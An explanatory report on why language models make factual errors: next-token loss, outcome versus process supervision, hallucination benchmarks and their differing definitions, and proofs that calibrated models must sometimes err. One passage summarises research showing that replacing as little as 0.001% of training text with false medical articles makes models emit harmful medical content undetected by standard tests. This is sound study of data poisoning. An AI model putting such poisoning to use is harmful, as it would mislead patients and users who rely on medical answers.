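# How next-token training, outcome supervision and process supervision affect the factual reliability of language models

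## Next-token prediction, later training, and how factual errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. They then adjust it with example answers and with rewards, which may depend on the final answer alone (outcome supervision) or on the separate steps of reasoning (process supervision). No stage of this training gives the model a list of established facts to look up. Whether its statements can be more accurate than the text it learned from depends on how each kind of training changes its probabilities. It also depends on what counts as an error, since published error rates for the same model can differ by a factor of three.

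### From tokens to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: a common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

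The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and a real model spreads some probability over its whole vocabulary.) If the model then gives a full stop after "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, the continuation "Canberra." has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

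To turn probabilities into an answer, the software draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. In the example, about 15 runs in 100 would name Sydney, even though the model is the same in every run.

Developers can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the chance of "Sydney" falls from 15% to about 3%, and as T approaches zero the model always produces its most likely token. A lower temperature helps only when the true answer is already the most likely. If "Sydney" had been the most likely token, a lower temperature would have made the mistake more frequent. In practice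 the setting seems to matter little. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that error rates were largely stable across temperatures in *HalluHard*, a benchmark of long answers with citations.

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so a mistake can affect later tokens. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with each model and found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns.

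### The stages of training

Next-token training comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in a document, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the document's next token. Suppose the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15. The loss at that position is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, if the document says "Canberra", and −ln 0.15, or 1.90, if it says "Sydney". The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. The program then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to reduce this average. The loss measures how well the model predicts the document, whether or not the document is true.

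Next-token training produces a base model, which continues documents and does not necessarily answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions put one question after another.

All training after this point is called post-training. It usually begins with people or other models writing prompts and good responses. Developers then train the model on these examples with the same cross-entropy loss, and the model learns the form of a helpful reply. If some of the example responses are refusals to answer, it can learn that form too.

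Training with rewards differs in that the model writes the responses itself. A grader gives each response a number, the reward, and training makes the tokens of higher-scoring responses more probable. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict the score a response would receive. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a text of intermediate steps, before they give their final answer. Laboratories repeat and mix these stages, so the order in practice is less neat than described here.

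When a response includes a reasoning trace, the grader can judge the reasoning or only the final answer. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer, often by comparing it with a reference answer that the grader treats as correct. That single mark then applies to the whole response, including the reasoning.

Process supervision is feedback on each step leading to the answer, so a sound step can receive credit even if the final answer is wrong.

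A cook has 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3. How many eggs are left? The answer is 21. Here are two faulty responses.

| | Response A | Mark | Response B | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 × 6 = 26 | wrong | 4 × 6 = 24 | right |
| Step 2 | Subtract the 3 broken eggs | right | Subtract the 3 broken eggs | right |
| Step 3 | 26 − 3 = 21 | wrong | 24 − 3 = 20 | wrong |
| Final answer | 21 | right | 20 | wrong |

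Outcome supervision uses only the bottom row. Response A gets full marks because the errors in its two false steps happen to cancel, and response B gets nothing. Process supervision uses the three rows above, where B does better, with two sound steps to A's one.

### False statements, hallucinations and lucky guesses

The broadest category of error in a model's output is the false statement, which includes arithmetic mistakes, outdated facts and invented claims.

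"Hallucination" usually means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered with a term from statistics, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a kind of group purchase. All three answers were wrong, and none of the models responded with "I don't know" or a request for more context.

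A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in order to deceive. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in this sense. But an invented expansion of PGGB is not evidence of deceit, because there is no sign that the model had the right expansion available and withheld it.

A model's statement can also be true by luck. Suppose the model's training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model answers "March 7" anyway. The date will be right in about one of 365 such cases. A test that compares answers with a reference answer will mark that guess correct, even though the model had no more basis for it than for the wrong ones.

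Fan and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers this case. They count an output as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it is given support it, whether or not it is true. They exclude reasoning errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and errors that come from stale or skewed training data. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text has therefore hallucinated in the usual sense, but not in theirs. This matters for the idea that a model is only as truthful as its data, because under their definition bad data cannot cause hallucination.

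### Accuracy, abstention and calibration

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstaining, or declining to answer (for example, with "I don't know"), counts the same as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its accuracy by guessing.

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to statements and how often those statements are true. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a thousand statements and about 700 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. The model may state these probabilities in words, or researchers may compute them from its tokens. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that gave each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 would be perfectly calibrated on people it had no information about, but it would nearly always be wrong if it had to name a date. Calibration does provide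 a basis for abstaining, because a low probability then reliably indicates a likely error.

The term "hallucination rate" has no settled meaning. Benchmarks use different numerators and, more confusingly, different denominators.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. This format makes the answers easy to grade, but also easy to find for a model that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking with search. Since about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably faulty, models with search have almost no room left to improve. SimpleQA is still useful for testing what a model can recall without search, and whether it declines to answer when it cannot.

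### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a harder test of recall, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and they are meant to be answerable only by experts. Before each question, the model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

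A second model sorts the answers into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the number of answers in these four grades, Jackson and colleagues compute:

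accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate measures how a model behaves when it fails to find the right answer, not how often its statements are false.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines 10.

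| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68 / 100 | 68% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 22 / 100 | 22% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 22 / 90 | 24% |
| Hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience | 22 / 32 | 69% |
| Index | 68 − 22 | 46 |

Someone who read the 69% as the chance that a given response is false would overstate it about threefold.

Two models can give nearly the same number of wrong answers and still have very different hallucination rates. On the original questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's much larger Claude Fable 5.1 in September and reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, or about 24 wrong answers per 100. The larger model's hallucination rate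 was almost three times as high because Haiku declined most questions, while Fable 5.1 answered four times as many correctly and seldom declined the rest.

The index is harder to misread, but a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 when the benchmark launched in November 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were then more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

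Scores have since risen a great deal. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy and has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In the November 2026 standings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the index, now called the net score, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The standings appear to predate Claude Fable 5.2, which came out the same month and ranks first on Artificial Analysis' broader index of model ability, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

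Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, the same as in the worked example. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply roughly 59 right answers and only 5 wrong ones. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can hardly be above 48%; it achieved its very low hallucination rate while failing to give a fully correct answer to more than half of the questions. Which of these models is the most reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Using the net score means assuming that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good.

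### HalluHard

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both require short answers, while people often ask chatbots for long ones. HalluHard starts with 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions as the user, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming.

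The grading system splits each response into single claims, searches for the cited source, and reads its full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the system cannot find the source or if the source does not contain what the model attributes to it. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers had required answers that stay the same. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinations. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, import or function call.

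Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest error rate, averaging 30.2% over the four fields. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. Search lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. These models date from 2025 and all have successors, so the figures are better evidence of the kind of error models make than of how often current models make it.

Search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported content may have remained more common partly because many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results.

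The measurement also has some error. Two human annotators checked about 120 claims and agreed on the content of 92.5% of them. The automatic grader agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. Readers can safely interpret a 20-point gap between two models, but probably not a two-point gap.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 350 short questions, to see when models decline to answer. Some questions were about papers and artworks that the researchers had invented. Others were about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations or works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. The models declined more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles do not appear in the training text, while obscure real ones appear just enough to prompt a guess. They did not test this explanation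 directly, but it points to the training text as a possible source of such errors.

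## Why the truth of what a model says depends on its training text

Language models get most of their facts from next-token training, in which a false sentence counts as much as a true one. A model's facts and misconceptions therefore come largely from its training text. The model can still be more accurate than that text, because it can combine many sources that contain different mistakes.

### The argument from the loss

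The cross-entropy loss depends on the model's probabilities and on the text, and on nothing else. Kalai and colleagues write it as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, x is a passage from it, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to that passage, and E is the average. No term in the formula refers to what the passage is about.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. A standard identity shows why:

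L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ p̂) measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so training can lower the loss only by bringing the model's distribution closer to the text's.

Suppose two worlds contain exactly the same documents, including the same figure for the length of a certain river. The figure is correct in one world, but in the other it comes from a faulty measurement that everyone copied. Training produces the same model in both worlds, so its statement about the river is true in one and false in the other. The facts can affect the model only by affecting what people write. They often do, because people measure rivers, check timetables and correct each other's mistakes, so text on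 such subjects is usually accurate.

A model can still store many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The models could also use these facts to answer questions, so they had not merely memorised sentences. But a model stores a false birthday in the same way as a true one, and next-token training does not label either as true or false. Patterns inside the model may still correlate with truth, since true and false sentences tend to appear in different contexts.

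The argument also assumes unlimited text and a model flexible enough to match any distribution. Real training comes close to this ideal for common statements but falls well short for rare ones, which is one reason models make errors even when every sentence in their training text is true.

### A falsehood in 80 of 100 passages

Suppose that 100 passages in the training text describe what happens to people who often crack their knuckles. In 80 of them the answer is arthritis, which is false, and in 20 it is nothing much, which is true. (The numbers are invented.) If a model gives the falsehood a probability of q and the truth 1 − q, its average loss on the answer is

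L(q) = −0.80 ln q − 0.20 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.80/q + 0.20/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.80. The table gives the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of the falsehood | Probability of the truth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

A model that assigned the truth a probability of 0.95 would have almost five times the loss of a model that reproduced the text's 80/20 split between the falsehood and the truth. Further training on this text would make the first model less truthful. The same confidence in the falsehood would also raise the loss, but by less.

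Kalai and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why next-token training tends to produce calibrated models. If scaling a group of probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, the model has not yet reached the minimum. Their analysis assumes text without errors. This assumption matters because the model in the example exactly matches the frequency of each claim in the text, yet gives 80% probability to a claim that is never true.

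The model's answer then depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, it gives the false answer in about 80 of 100 runs. At 0.5, that rises to 94. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, it gives the false answer every time, even though a fifth of the passages in the training text were right. If the proportions were reversed, greedy decoding would give the true answer every time.

The wording of the prompt matters too, because the model learns how often each claim follows a particular context. Suppose the 20 true passages all come from medical textbooks and the 80 false ones from online forums. The loss is then lowest if the model gives the true answer after textbook-style text and the false one after forum-style text, so a user could get either answer from the same model.

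### The parts of data quality

"Data quality" covers at least six properties, and a text can have some of them without the others.

| Property | Meaning | Likely result if it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of passages on a question that give the true answer | A falsehood becomes the most probable answer |
| Repetition | How often the text states a fact, and in how many wordings | The model does not retain the fact |
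| Consistency of errors | Whether the false passages agree with each other | Errors that agree can outweigh the truth |
| Coverage | Whether the text states the fact at all | The model has to infer or guess |
| Recency | Whether the text is still true when someone asks | The model gives an answer that used to be true |
| Signs of source | Names, web addresses or style that show where a passage comes from | The model cannot treat good and bad sources differently |

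Outdated passages can produce an 80/20 split in the training text even if every passage was true when it was written. If a country moved its capital last year, most passages would still name the old one.

A source can also be out of date even when its other safeguards are good. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text. Their supplement sorts The Pile's sources by how easily someone could have added misinformation when the collection was made. Ordinary web pages and discussion sites count as vulnerable, while the stable sources include medical journals, court opinions and Project Gutenberg, a library of books published before 1919. Nobody can plant a new falsehood in books that old, but their medical advice may well be obsolete.

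### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether language models repeat false beliefs from their training text. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. *TruthfulQA* calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high probability in the model's training text. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, answered that they may develop arthritis.

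The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one sixtieth of its size. The argument from the loss predicts this for questions of this kind, because a larger model fits the training text, including its misconceptions, more closely. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

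GPT-3's low score is partly a result of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 with that experience in mind. Odd wording may also have caused some of the model's errors. To check this, they asked questions with the same wording pattern that did not involve misconceptions. Larger models did better on those, so imitation is a more likely explanation than wording.

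The scores are long out of date. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports about 85% on TruthfulQA for gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model from OpenAI. That model was also given retrieved documents and had been post-trained, so its score does not measure how truthful next-token training alone would have made it. But the score does show that the relation between size and falsehood seen in 2021 does not hold generally.

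### Small amounts of medical misinformation

Lin and colleagues tested finished models and had no control over the training text. Alber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and in some runs they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text with false medical articles. The models trained on the altered text produced more harmful medical content, and according to the technology site TechSpot they did so even on medical topics that the false articles did not address.

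When the researchers reduced the share of replaced tokens to only 0.001%, the models were still more likely to repeat medical errors. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information, but that figure includes errors that a model would also have made after training on the original text.

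For a given answer, the share of false passages on that question matters much more than their share of the whole collection, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. An effect from one token in 100,000 is therefore consistent with the idea that a model reproduces frequencies. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles of 600 tokens each. If all of these articles concern one narrow subject, they may be a sizeable part of what the model learns about it.

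The models trained on false articles did as well as the others on the standard tests of medical language models. Such tests average over many topics, so they can easily miss damage to a few. Alber and colleagues had more success screening the models' output against an outside database of established relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though according to the review about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. Unlike the training text, the database contained only relationships that its makers had accepted as true, so it could be used to check the output.

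### Repetition and irrelevant text

A true sentence in the training text is of little use if the model does not retain the fact, and retention depends on how often the fact appears. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter only when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, in varying sentences. When training presented each fact 100 times, they stored about half as much. *ContinuousBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from privacy-protected artificial text, found that models learned facts that were repeated many times but did not recover facts that appeared only once.

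One explanation is that models forget facts that their training text doesn't repeat. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted invented facts into the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to each one. Each encounter raised that probability a little, but the gain faded unless the text repeated the fact. Repetition helps a falsehood in the same way, so a popular myth has an advantage over a correction that few people have written down.

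Text that isn't false can also reduce how much a model learns from the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of useful biographies and "junk", which made up seven eighths of the tokens. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. These models stored up to 20 times less of the useful information than models trained without junk, even though both saw every useful fact 100 times. Training for longer, until the models had seen each useful fact 1,000 times, reduced the shortfall to a factor of 1.3.

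The junk text did no harm when it repeatedly described the same 1,000 people. The damage came from many facts that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn. The experiment does not show what the same amount of false text would do, but it suggests that removing worthless text can improve a model's recall even if none of it was false.

### Learning which sources to rely on

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a simple remedy. They put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The 20-fold loss at 100 presentations shrank to a factor of two, and with 300 presentations it disappeared. The model had learned from the training text alone that passages with this token were worth storing.

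Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing truth, as distinct from usefulness, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random strings. Some training examples defined a string, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and others were questions and answers about "xyz". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second tag never did.

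The researchers then continued training the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, on definitions of new strings. This second round included no questions and answers, and nothing else in it showed which definitions were right. The model's later answers still agreed with the definitions more often when those definitions carried the reliable tag. The first round had taught it to learn more from text with that tag.

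The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. However, when the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this discrepancy.

"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. If most of the text repeated the same falsehood, a source that stated the truth would look unreliable.

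Models also distinguish between sources in their prompts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting statements from invented sources. The models favoured government bodies and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference. The experiment tested repetition in prompts, but repetition in training text can also lead a model to favour the less reliable source.

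### Text written by other models

Language models generate a growing share of the text on the web. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, quality can fall with each generation, a decline researchers call model collapse.

A model trained on another model's output can lose rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 passages, the chance that none contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a later model trained only on those passages cannot recover the fact. Keeping the original text in the training data avoids this loss.

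Low temperatures cause a second problem. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two claims. In the knuckle example, the odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the falsehood become 16 to 1 in the generated text. If a second model learns that text exactly and generates more at the same temperature, the odds become 256 to 1, and the falsehood is almost universal. The same would happen to a true claim that started with odds of 4 to 1.

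*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments on repeated training with generated text. Over several rounds, a model's continuation of a dietitian's biography increasingly changed the institutions and qualifications, and by the fifth round it ended in stray web-page text such as "Related Links". In these experiments, a measure of bias generally worsened before scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell significantly. A good score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that training on generated text has not damaged a model.

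### When a model is more accurate than its text

The main objection to the claim that a model can only be as truthful as its training text is that true statements agree with each other while mistakes often do not. A person's birthday, for example, has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones. If sources make their mistakes independently, the truth can be the most common answer even when most of the text is false.

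If 80 of 100 passages are again false but give 40 different wrong answers, with two passages for each, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the truth and 0.02 to each wrong answer. Greedy decoding then produces the truth every time. In the knuckle example, the same share of passages was false, but they all gave the same wrong answer, so greedy decoding was always wrong.

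Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a large network of facts about invented people and places. They simulated "experts" who each had a random 20% of the facts right. For each remaining fact, the expert gave a wrong name of the right type, such as the wrong country. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on millions of paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the individual experts' 20%.

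Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* why the sampling temperature matters. If all sources write about the same questions equally often, a model that minimises the loss reproduces the average of their distributions. Its expected score at a temperature of 1 is then the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best source's score. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the answers that are most likely under that average, much like taking a vote, and the model can then score higher than every source.

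Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They attribute this to its training data, which was not diverse enough for the players' errors to cancel out.

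A vote fails when the sources share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. They split the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different accuracy s in each area. An expert wrote down a given fact with probability

αs + (1 − α)

At α = 0, experts write about everything, including areas they know little about. At α = 1, an expert who is right about 10% of an area writes down only 10% of its facts. Experts in this test knew as little as 1% of the facts overall. With enough of them and α close to 1, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as α fell. Whether this effect helps in practice depends on the subject, since few people without training write about tensor calculus but many write about diets.

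A model can also state truths that appear nowhere in its training text. If one source names a person's employer and another gives the city where that employer is based, the model may combine the two. Abreu and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model on such questions, where no single expert behind the training text had both facts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. The training text supplied all the facts, but the model's accuracy depended on how well it could combine them.

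In these experiments, the errors are either scattered by design or probably scattered because of the subject chosen. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered errors with consistent ones. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In the other, all the false solutions to a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule.

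The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one false solution. With random errors this is misleading. Suppose there are ten possible errors and the model cannot predict which one will appear. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 0.50 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution would win every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all possible errors:

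share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50% on this measure, however many errors were possible.

For a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors. The simple comparison had greatly exaggerated this advantage, giving 87.4%. Against a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the solutions. Larger models gave similar results. With 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 56.6% against random errors and 49.3% against a consistent false rule.

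The gap between the models was larger in the answers they generated than in these shares. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of the problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones. Some of that gap comes from the voting effect, since random errors split their probability among many alternatives.

It remains unclear why models favour the correct solution more than its frequency alone would explain. In an early version of his paper, Krestnikov argued that correct answers are easier to compress, because one rule generates all of them while random errors have to be memorised one by one. He withdrew that explanation after his controls failed to support it. The preference seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the share of the correct solution fell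 to 43.4% in a model with 474 million parameters, although the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the text.

One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception to the pattern. It left the correct solution with a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained on narrow text. A large model has more ways to detect that a false system conflicts with the rest of what it has learned.

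But ordinary text gave a similar result when the falsehoods were consistent. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made a second version that replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on an equal mix of the two versions gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of test pairs, no better than chance.

With unequal mixes of mathematics problems, the models favored the more common kind of solution. When 60% of the solutions used the consistent false rule, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of test pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions used the false rule, the same proportion as in the knuckle example.

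## Why accurate training text does not remove all errors

A language model trained only on accurate text would still make false statements. Any collection of text leaves out facts that nobody could work out from the rest, such as most people's birthdays. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays can still produce dates for these people, and nearly all will be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a lower limit on how often models make such errors after next-token training. The same four researchers published the proof in *Nature* in 2026, in the paper with the PGGB example. Errors on facts that the training text does state have other causes.

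### Producing true statements and recognising them

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free training text. But both predict new text poorly, so Kalai and colleagues have to show that errors follow from predicting text well. They do this by connecting text generation to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones.

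Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and F are false. The training text is a sample from a distribution p that contains only valid statements. Now build a test in which half of the items come from p and the other half are false statements picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/F, count the model's verdict as "valid", and otherwise as "false". Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper then holds for any language model:

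err ≥ 2m − V/F − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The share of the model's output that is false |
| m | The share of test items that the model sorts wrongly |
| V/F | The number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones |
| δ | The difference between the total probability that the model and the text give to statements above the threshold |

If false statements greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

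The proof considers statements above and below the probability threshold of 1/F separately. Above it, the model's sorting mistakes are all false statements. Each makes up 1/(2F) of the test but more than 1/F of the model's output, so together they add at least twice as much to err as to m.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements to which the model assigns too little probability. Let b be the total probability of statements below the threshold in the training text. The text contains only valid statements and makes up half of the test, so these mistakes add b/2 to m. By the definition of δ, the model assigns a total probability of at least b − δ to statements below the threshold. At most V of those statements are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/F, so valid statements account for at most V/F of this total. The rest, at least b − V/F − δ, falls on false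 statements. Adding this bound to the one for statements above the threshold gives the theorem.

Suppose the only topic is one person's birthday, which the training sample omits. One date is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong, so m = 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. According to the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

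Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model can learn to recognise misspelled words it has never seen, so m is close to zero and the theorem does not require any errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the two cases to classifying photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to predict a pet's birthday from a photograph.

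### The singleton rate

Nobody can easily measure m for a real collection of text, but for facts that follow no pattern, we can instead count how many appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) found the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Such sentences are common in ordinary text, so a good predictor should give them some probability, but nearly every one that a model makes up will be false. If half of such sentences appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates.

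Their analysis did not include prompts or the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both. In this version, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of candidates, and knowing one answer does not help with any other. Each of the N training examples contains a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question whose correct answer appears exactly once in the training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

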